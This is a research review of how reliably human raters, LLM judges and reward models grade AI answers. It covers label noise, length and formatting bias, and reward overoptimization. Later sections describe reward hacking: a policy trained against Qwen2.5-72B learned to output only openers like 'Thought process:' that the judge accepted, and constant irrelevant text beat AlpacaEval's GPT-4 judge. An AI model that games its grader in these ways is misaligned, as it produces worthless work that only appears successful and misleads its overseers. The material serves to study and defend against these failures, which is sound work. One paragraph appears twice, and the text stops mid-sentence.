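Wu then tested 15 language models as possible replacements. Each model chose an answer and was then told that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When models rejected the claim, Wu attributes this to shallow text matching, because some models accepted it much more often when their earlier reply contained only the choice and no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But only four models became significantly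 more likely to accept the claim, and six still corrected it almost every time.

Social pressure had a larger effect. When the user said the other answer was much better, the median model changed its judgment 91% of the time. Nobody normally argues with a judge during training, but an answer could contain a persuasive claim about its own quality.

### How much wrong labels matter

Unreliable labels would matter less if reward models could average out the errors. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model, and 33% for the other. Accuracy on test pairs was less sensitive: for the first model, it fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels swapped and reached chance only at 50%,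 where the labels carry no information.

Wu takes this as evidence that the usual accuracy figure misses serious damage. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, randomly swapped labels shrink the score gap between two answers even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer. The score gap is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If 22% of the labels are swapped at random, the preferred answer wins only 67% of the comparisons and the gap falls to about 0.70. GRPO would largely cancel this change, because it divides the scores by their spread within the group.

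When Wu swapped a random 30% of the labels, the smaller reward model chose differently from one trained on the original labels on about 20% of test pairs. This rose to 40% when Wu instead swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. Human errors are probably more common on close pairs, so experiments with random errors may make reward models look more robust than they are.

### Experts with different standards

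Better-qualified raters don't necessarily agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session practising with the same scales. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

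The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases, and averaging those scores to 3 would reflect neither psychiatrist's standard.

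The low correlations somewhat overstate the problem for training because they count differences in strictness as disagreement. A strict rater and a lenient one who rank the answers in the same order would push a policy in the same direction. But a grader that copied the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2 would give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict over priorities. Seven people compared answers in 23 selected cases. They agreed 92% of the time on which answer had more of a particular quality, such as specific detail, but only 62% of the time on which answer was better overall. Across 50,013 pairs, 21 LLM judges showed a smaller gap, agreeing 88% of the time on qualities and 74% on the better answer. Adding raters would show how common each set of priorities is, but developers would still have to decide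 which one to train for.

Different priorities don't fully explain why judges disagree. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66% of the time on which had the more correct final answer. A final answer's correctness can often be checked, unlike the right balance between detail and brevity.

### Questions with known answers

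Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, tested whether judges could pick the correct answer rather than the one people preferred. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error.

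GPT-4o chose correctly in 51% of pairs with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one. A judge that flipped a coin each time would contradict itself on half of the pairs and score only 25%, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's results as barely better than guessing. The best model they tested, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 81%.

They also had models answer the questions themselves. Overall, most models judged about as well as they solved, but the results differed by subject.

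| Model | Solves, overall | Judges, overall | Solves, maths | Judges, maths | Solves, coding | Judges, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

Models that reason at length before answering mostly judged better than standard ones. With the more elaborate prompt, o1-preview scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 73%, against GPT-4o's 57%. The advantage was uneven, with o1-mini scoring only 66%, and Tan and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement in every model. Newer models can still miss errors when checking a whole chain of reasoning instead of choosing between two answers. On a set of difficult solutions in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the real defects,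 though most of the defects it reported were real. GPT-5.4 did considerably better.

A judge's ability to solve a question itself matters most when nobody supplies the correct answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) had experts mark whether models' answers to difficult questions were correct. LLM judges agreed with the experts much less on questions the judges couldn't answer themselves. A reference answer written by a person helped a great deal, and a weaker judge with a good reference could outperform a stronger judge with a reference written by a model. This still saves work, because a person can write one reference and use it to check thousands of answers, but the judge then depends on that reference being right.

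### When a model may replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same examples. The test sets aside one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the model match the remaining people's labels. The model gets some allowance because it is cheaper. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. In experiments on ten datasets, some models passed on some tasks but not on others.

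This is a better test than a fixed QWK threshold because it compares the model with the people it would replace. But it still treats the other raters as the standard. If three raters always gave every answer a 2, a 3 and a 4 respectively, a program that always gave a 3 would pass without reading the answers. It would be closer to the other two raters' scores than the first or third rater is, and would tie with the second.

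Agreement scores also don't show which kind of error a judge makes. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), two judges had almost the same chance-corrected agreement with legal experts, 0.726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for GPT-5.4. Gemini wrongly rejected about three answers for every one it wrongly accepted, while GPT-5.4 made the two errors nearly equally often. The developers chose GPT-5.4, which makes sense for estimating how many answers are good. A stricter judge might be safer for training, where a single wrongly accepted answer in a group of failures is reinforced very strongly, but it would also reject more of the policy's rare successes.

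### An outcome that neither defines

We can tell whether an automated grader or a human rater is the better judge only by scoring both against an outcome that neither defines. JudgeBench does this for questions with a checkable answer. For writing, Powers and colleagues compared human and e-rater scores with outside signs of writing skill and found a slight advantage for the human scores. Measuring agreement between the two sets of scores couldn't have revealed that advantage.

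For a chatbot's advice, the outcome might be whether the user solved the problem, or whether someone in distress later sought help. Such outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, and many things besides the advice affect them. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences of mental-health advice can take months or years to appear.

A useful study would have an automated grader and several people score the same answers before the outcome is known, then compare how well each set of scores predicts it. Some of the answers should come from a policy trained on that grader's scores, because a grader could predict the outcome well for ordinary answers and still fail on the kind that such training produces.

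## Whether the preference for length and formatting comes from graders or from people

Length is the surface feature that researchers have studied most, and people reward it too. A grader that favours long answers may have learned to do so from human labels, or it may exaggerate what people like. Long answers may also simply be better. Three measurements help to distinguish these possibilities:

- The length correlation is how closely scores follow the number of words.
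- The excess is how much more a grader favours length than people do when they judge the same texts.
- The padding effect is how much a score changes when a text gets longer but its content stays the same.

Only the padding effect isolates length itself. Most studies report one of the other two, which researchers can calculate from existing scores. To measure the padding effect, they have to write padding and check that it adds nothing.

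Agreement statistics can fail to show that automated graders favor length more than people do. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 short requests by learners of English. In the simulation, language models give longer requests higher scores, but people don't. The models' combined scores still meet the usual thresholds for scoring programs, with a QWK of 0.72 and an average almost equal to the human one. Kishore detects the models' preference by subtracting the human score for each request from the models' score and fitting a line to the differences against length. The difference grows by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length.

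### Essays

Human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. This is why, as Attali and Burstein remark, a program that measures only length can agree with human raters nearly as well as they agree with each other. Perelman argues that the link between length and score appears mainly in short timed tests. He combined figures from testing reports with data from writing tests he had given at MIT, and he also cites one study of untimed essays written for a psychology course.

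| Writing conditions | Variance in scores explained by length | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | about 20% | 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed, at most 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

Perelman concludes that length becomes the main influence on the score when students have little time to write about something they may never have considered. But students who write a lot in 25 minutes may also be fluent and have the most to say, while almost anyone can fill the space in three days. The table contains only length correlations, so it is consistent with both explanations.

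Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found that language models neither copied nor exaggerated the human preference for long essays. They had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from ASAP 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 6, using the official rubric but no scored examples. The models' QWK with the human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.60, and larger models were not reliably better. Four Claude models scored the first 50 essays, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.75, about the level of agreement between two human raters. With so few essays, the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

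The human scores correlated more strongly with essay length (0.73) than those of any of the 18 open-weight models did (median 0.42, highest 0.51). In the shortest fifth of the essays, up to 234 words, the median model gave scores 0.52 points higher than people did. In the longest fifth, 478 words or more, it gave scores 0.78 points lower.

Some of this gap could be noise. The median model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.53. If they were just the human scores plus random error, they would correlate with length at about 0.39 (0.53 × 0.73), even though length counted as much as it did in the human scores. But if those errors were independent, two models would correlate with each other at only about 0.28 (0.53 squared), and the median agreement between models was a QWK of 0.53. So the models share a standard that differs from the human one. Dividing the models' correlation with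 length, 0.42, by the square root of 0.53 roughly corrects for their disagreement with each other and gives 0.58, which is still below the 0.73 for human scores.

The models also compressed the scale, giving 97% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85%. Essays that people scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people scored 1 got 2.15. Since the best essays were mostly long, a model that rarely gives high scores will underrate long essays even if it ignores length.

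Rangel and Davalos then tested whether a small set of human scores could correct both problems. They combined the average score from the three best models, $m$, with the essay's length, and divided the result into six score levels using five cut-points. In one trial with 100 human-scored essays, the formula was

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words})$$

and the cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. One essay of 610 words got a 3 from all three models. Its $s$ is about 3.7, above three of the cut-points, so its final score is 4. (The human score was 5.) With the same model scores and half the words, $s$ would be about 2.75 and the final score 3.

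| Method | QWK with people | Essays scored 5 or 6 by people that also get 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% |
| Three best models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% |
| Length alone with cut-points | 0.688 | 58% |
| Three best models and length with cut-points | 0.758 | 71% |

These figures are averages over 40 random selections of 100 essays, each tested on the other 900. Word count matched human scores more closely than any of the open-weight models did, and adding it to the models' scores raised agreement to the human level. The combination reached an agreement of 0.716 with 25 human-scored essays and 0.771 with 400.

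This correction works well for predicting human scores, but it may not produce better scores. Doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to $s$, the same as 1.7 extra points from all three models, so a student who knew the formula would pad their essay. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result has consequences, because a model that gives length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes. They recommend reporting the length-only result as a baseline, to show how much of a grader's agreement goes beyond what length alone achieves.

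The correction also depends on the topic. The formula averaged 0.74 when fitted on six topics and tested on a seventh, but length alone reached only 0.49 on essays about car-free cities, which were the longest in the sample.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared correlations between essay length and score in three collections of essays, using the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. A holistic rubric has one overall score, while an analytic rubric has separate scores for qualities such as grammar and organisation.

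| Collection | Rubric | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, school essays | Holistic | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, learners of English | Three qualities | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | Six qualities | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The excess changes sign across the table mostly because the human correlation ranges from 0.18 to 0.71, while the model's stays between 0.33 and 0.47. Readers may favor long essays more when they give a single overall score than when they score grammar separately. But the collections also differ in their writers and scales, so the rubric may not be the cause.

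### Chatbot answers

Some early LLM judges strongly favored padded answers. For their MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the preference from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. Their three datasets were general questions with human labels, technical questions with labels based on users' votes, and dialogues in which a model had deliberately written a better and a worse reply.

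| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gained in training that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

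The people who labelled the general questions favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time and nothing else matters, it scores only ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, higher. But this reward model predicted just 61.5% of the labels correctly, so it had learned little else, and even this small effect accounted for about half of the variance in its scores for answers to the same question. A policy that maximises such a reward will mostly learn to write more. Singhal and colleagues also found that when the reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

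The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens for the general questions. This reproduced nearly all of the improvement. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the policy trained for length averaged only 118 tokens on those questions, compared with 230 after ordinary training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training for length must have changed the answers in other ways, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model led the policy to add description instead of repetition. Language models chose the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been equally satisfied.

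Formatting has a similar effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected 200 answers with each kind of formatting, removed the formatting, and had graders compare the two versions. A grader indifferent to formatting would prefer the formatted version 50% of the time.

| Formatting | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX reward model | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98% |
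| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15% | 55% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27% |

People share some of these preferences. In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, the winning answers were longer and had more bold type and lists. GPT-4's preference for these features was usually stronger in the datasets it had labelled, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. But the voters compared ordinary answers, not two versions of the same answer, so the results may partly reflect better chatbots using more formatting.

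The same paper suggests that the grading instructions matter too. The answers people preferred were 20% longer than the ones they rejected. When GPT-4 chose between answers overall, its winners were 36% longer, but when it rated four specific qualities, such as truthfulness, they were 13% longer. The answers differed between datasets, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very few labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues began with 71,600 pairs from which they had removed all lists and bold type. A reward model trained on them preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the version with a list won, equal to only 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A reward model can therefore strongly prefer lists even if the human raters behind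 its training data do not.

More recent judges still favour longer answers more than people do, but only slightly on average. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%. When rating overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 percentage points less often than people if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points more often if one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The gap between judges and people was largest (6.5 points) when they were asked which answer sounded more natural, and smallest (1.4 points) when they were asked which better did what the user had asked.

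Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't isolate the effect of padding, because the longer answers also had different content. A judge may have credited useful details that a person skimmed over. Only one person labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed the label, so the human figure is also uncertain.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to isolating length. It uses a model to make correct solutions to school mathematics problems wordier, to an average of 477 words, while keeping them correct. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to a wrong one in either form. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy, while some leading newer ones chose it less often, which means they penalised the extra words. Reward models therefore don't inevitably prefer length, whatever the source of the original preference.

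### Why essays and chatbot answers differ

Language models' judgments correlate less strongly with length than people's do when scoring timed school essays, but somewhat more strongly when comparing chatbot answers. There are at least three possible explanations for this difference.

Length may carry different information in the two settings. A long essay is some evidence of skill because a student with 25 minutes can't easily add 300 good words, whereas a chatbot can easily add 300 words to any answer. People may adjust for this difference while graders apply much the same standard to both, which would fit the model's steady correlations in Kucia and colleagues' table.

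The task format could also matter. The essay graders gave almost every essay one of three scores, so a slight preference for length would often leave the score unchanged. In a comparison, a slight preference can decide the winner whenever the answers are otherwise equal. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges declared far fewer ties than people did. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges all disagreed with the human label, the person had chosen a tie.

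Alternatively, essay readers may overvalue length, and the models may be right to give it less weight. Kucia and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that the model follows the rubric more strictly than the readers do. Human readers mostly saw through the repeated paragraphs in the 2001 attempt to fool e-rater, but competent padding is much harder to notice.

An experiment could decide between these explanations by varying content and length separately. *Penalizing Length* (2025) does this for automated graders of translations, testing the effects of adding correct content and adding words separately. For essays and chatbot answers, researchers could write four versions of each text, combining few or many points with few or many words. Independent readers would check that the wordy versions added no content. People and automated graders would then score each version alone and compare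 the versions in pairs.

If essay readers gave higher scores to wordier versions that made the same points, they would be overvaluing length, and the models' lower correlation with length would be an advantage. If readers rewarded longer versions only for making more points, the models would be missing real quality. If the graders favoured wordy versions in pairs but not when scoring them alone, the pairwise format would be responsible. Few studies have people and graders judge the same padded texts, so none of these explanations has much direct support yet.

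### Correcting for length, and the cost

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its developers at first left length uncorrected because people had shown similar biases in their data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that, according to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, would probably not have worked on people. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

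$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over baseline $b$, and the last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by that difference's standard deviation, then applies the tanh function, which levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

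Suppose the model's general advantage is −0.4, the length coefficient $\phi$ is 1 and the instruction term is 0.

| Model's answer compared with the baseline's | Length term | Predicted chance of winning | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 59% | 40% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.96 | 64% | 40% |

The correction removed most of the effect of asking for longer answers. Before correction, the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. After correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This improvement could be chance (p = 0.07), but if it is real, it is evidence that GPT-4 favored long answers more than Arena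 voters did. The voters like long answers too, so removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation if GPT-4 had liked them only as much as the voters did.

A length correction can be gamed. A developer can cut all of a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. Dubois and colleagues added a restriction on $\phi$ that lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length requested from one model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, which makes it unclear what a perfect correction would do.

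Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, produced a more extreme failure by submitting the same irrelevant text as the answer to every AlpacaEval question. It won 76.9% of comparisons, and the length correction raised that to 86.5% because the text was short. The best verified real model had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. The text worked by confusing GPT-4 about what it was comparing, and constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1%. A correction for style couldn't have fixed this failure, because it didn't come from a preference for any style.

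Chatbot Arena's style control applies a similar regression to human votes. It adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots. Voters did prefer the answers they chose, so style control improves the ranking only if the formatting didn't make those answers more useful. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, for example, though it is only a surface feature in an essay about friendship.

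Regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding either, since both add words. Suppose that useful facts and padding vary equally and independently across a set of answers, and that each fact or piece of padding takes 40 words. A biased grader correctly adds 1 point for each fact but also adds 0.5 for each piece of padding. On average, its scores rise by 0.75 for every 40 extra words, so a correction for length subtracts that amount.

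| Added to an answer | Correct change in score | Biased grader | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful fact | +1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| One piece of padding | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Both | +1 | +1.5 | 0 |

The corrected grader no longer rewards padding, but its reward for a useful fact has fallen by three-quarters, and it gives no credit for a fact that comes with some padding. Even if the original grader had ignored padding, the same correction would have halved the reward for each fact.

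Developers can also correct the reward model before training a policy. Dubois and colleagues describe a reward model that predicts an answer's length as well as its reward, with training that tries to separate the two. The policy can then train on the part of the reward that doesn't depend on length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues explored a similar two-part reward model for formatting, because deleting all the formatted examples removed too much data and still left some preference for bold type. According to *One Bias After Another*, earlier research found that methods for separating length from reward often overcorrect, which leads to poor results later.

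A simpler approach is to balance the training pairs so that the shorter answer wins as often as the longer one. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the reward model's accuracy on general questions fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Some of that loss is misleading, because the test labels also favoured longer answers. On technical questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary one while writing much shorter answers. On dialogues, balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length, and the policy did worse.

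Penalizing length may also change the policy in unintended ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted either 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

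Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the policy shifting to another feature that the reward model scores highly once length no longer raises the reward. The policy might instead have dropped its caveats because they add words. Either way, testing the reward model on existing answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it appeared only in the answers that the policy wrote after training. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a side effect. They recommend training policies on the corrected reward and checking how the answers change in confidence and flattery of users, as well as in length.

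## How training finds a grader's flaws

If a grader overrates answers with a fault that appears in one answer in 1,000, its accuracy on a fixed sample barely falls, but training can spread the fault through most of what the policy writes. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from many has a similar effect even if the policy never changes. If a developer generates 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the fault, and the developer will choose that answer if the grader overrates it by enough.

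Choosing the highest-scoring answer from many has a similar effect, even if the policy never changes. If a developer generates 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the fault, and the developer will keep that answer if the grader overrates it by enough.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They also had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which supplied the proxy reward.

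They raised the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the proxy's scores. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

Gao and colleagues define the distance $d$ between the policy and its starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

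$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the gain rise more steeply, and a larger $\beta$ makes it fall sooner. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and returns to zero at a distance of 5. The gain always returns to zero at twice the peak's distance on the first curve, and at about 2.7 times the peak's distance on the second.

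The best-of-n curve passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. (That is a smaller step than it sounds, because the distance grows only from about 2.4 to 3.2.)

Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the fall in gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. This is somewhat surprising, because a more capable policy could plausibly find the proxy's faults sooner, but two sizes are too few for a firm conclusion.

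In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread. Selecting answers that score two points higher on the proxy then raises the gold reward by one point on average, and the other point is noise. The gold reward never goes down. For it to fall, the proxy must rely on something that accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example.

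They also estimate the value of collecting fresh labels during training. If developers train a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, and each round covers an equal part of the distance, the second curve becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

This supports the view that graders need a continuing supply of human ratings, but it is a calculation, not an experiment. The formula implies that ten rounds would make the highest attainable gain ten times as large, but Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

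Collecting more labels before training seems to help much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, moving further brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so the policy can safely use twice the KL divergence, but its gain rises by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights a policy's answers, not reinforcement learning.

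Methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' second curve also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

In all of these experiments a model supplied the gold reward, so any error it shared with the proxy went undetected. The curves also show averages over many answers, so a developer can't use them to tell which flaw a policy will exploit.

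### Judges that accept empty answers

Sometimes the flaw is easy to see. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model, as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

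Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of graders ten such strings as answers to questions from five test sets. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty answers that a grader accepts.

| Judge | ":" on school arithmetic | "Thought process:" on school arithmetic | Average over all strings and test sets | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89.2% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
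| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.8% | 90.9% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 21.1% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 16.9% | 34.0% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned to check answers | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges had looked reliable on ordinary answers. On 500 answers that people had also checked, chance-corrected agreement with the human judgments was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Those answers were another model's attempts to solve the problems, so hardly any would have been empty.

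The last row of the table shows Zhao and colleagues' fix. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned a judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. None of the ten test strings appeared in the fragments, so the judge hadn't simply memorised them. Its agreement with people stayed at 0.90.

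The repair did less than the contrast with Qwen2.5-72B suggests, because fine-tuning on the 160,000 ordinary answers had already cut the smaller model's average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Training on the empty answers removed most of what remained, which was mainly on general reasoning questions.

Changing the instructions was less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason before its verdict and took the majority of five verdicts, the average rate at which it accepted empty answers fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from mixed subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school arithmetic. Leaving the question out of the prompt reduced the rate to zero on arithmetic, but it was still 50.1% on general reasoning. A judge that sees an easy question may solve it and then compare its own solution, instead of the empty answer, with the reference.

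Newer judges vary in which strings they accept and how often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two models from 2026 by submitting 14 strings as answers to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems and almost never accepted any other string. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and no other string on more than 0.4%.

Developers could avoid such faults by checking mathematics with fixed rules, but rules reject correct answers in unexpected formats. According to Lyu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers recognise more of the correct answers but also accept gibberish, empty symbols and bare claims of correctness. One verifier often accepted such strings in tests, yet no policy exploited it in training. A policy did exploit a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from the same model. Developers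 therefore can't tell from a list of a grader's faults which ones will affect training.

### Which flaw a policy exploits

A policy can't learn to use a trick that it never tries. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the starting policy writes a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With $N$ answers per training step, a pattern's exposure is

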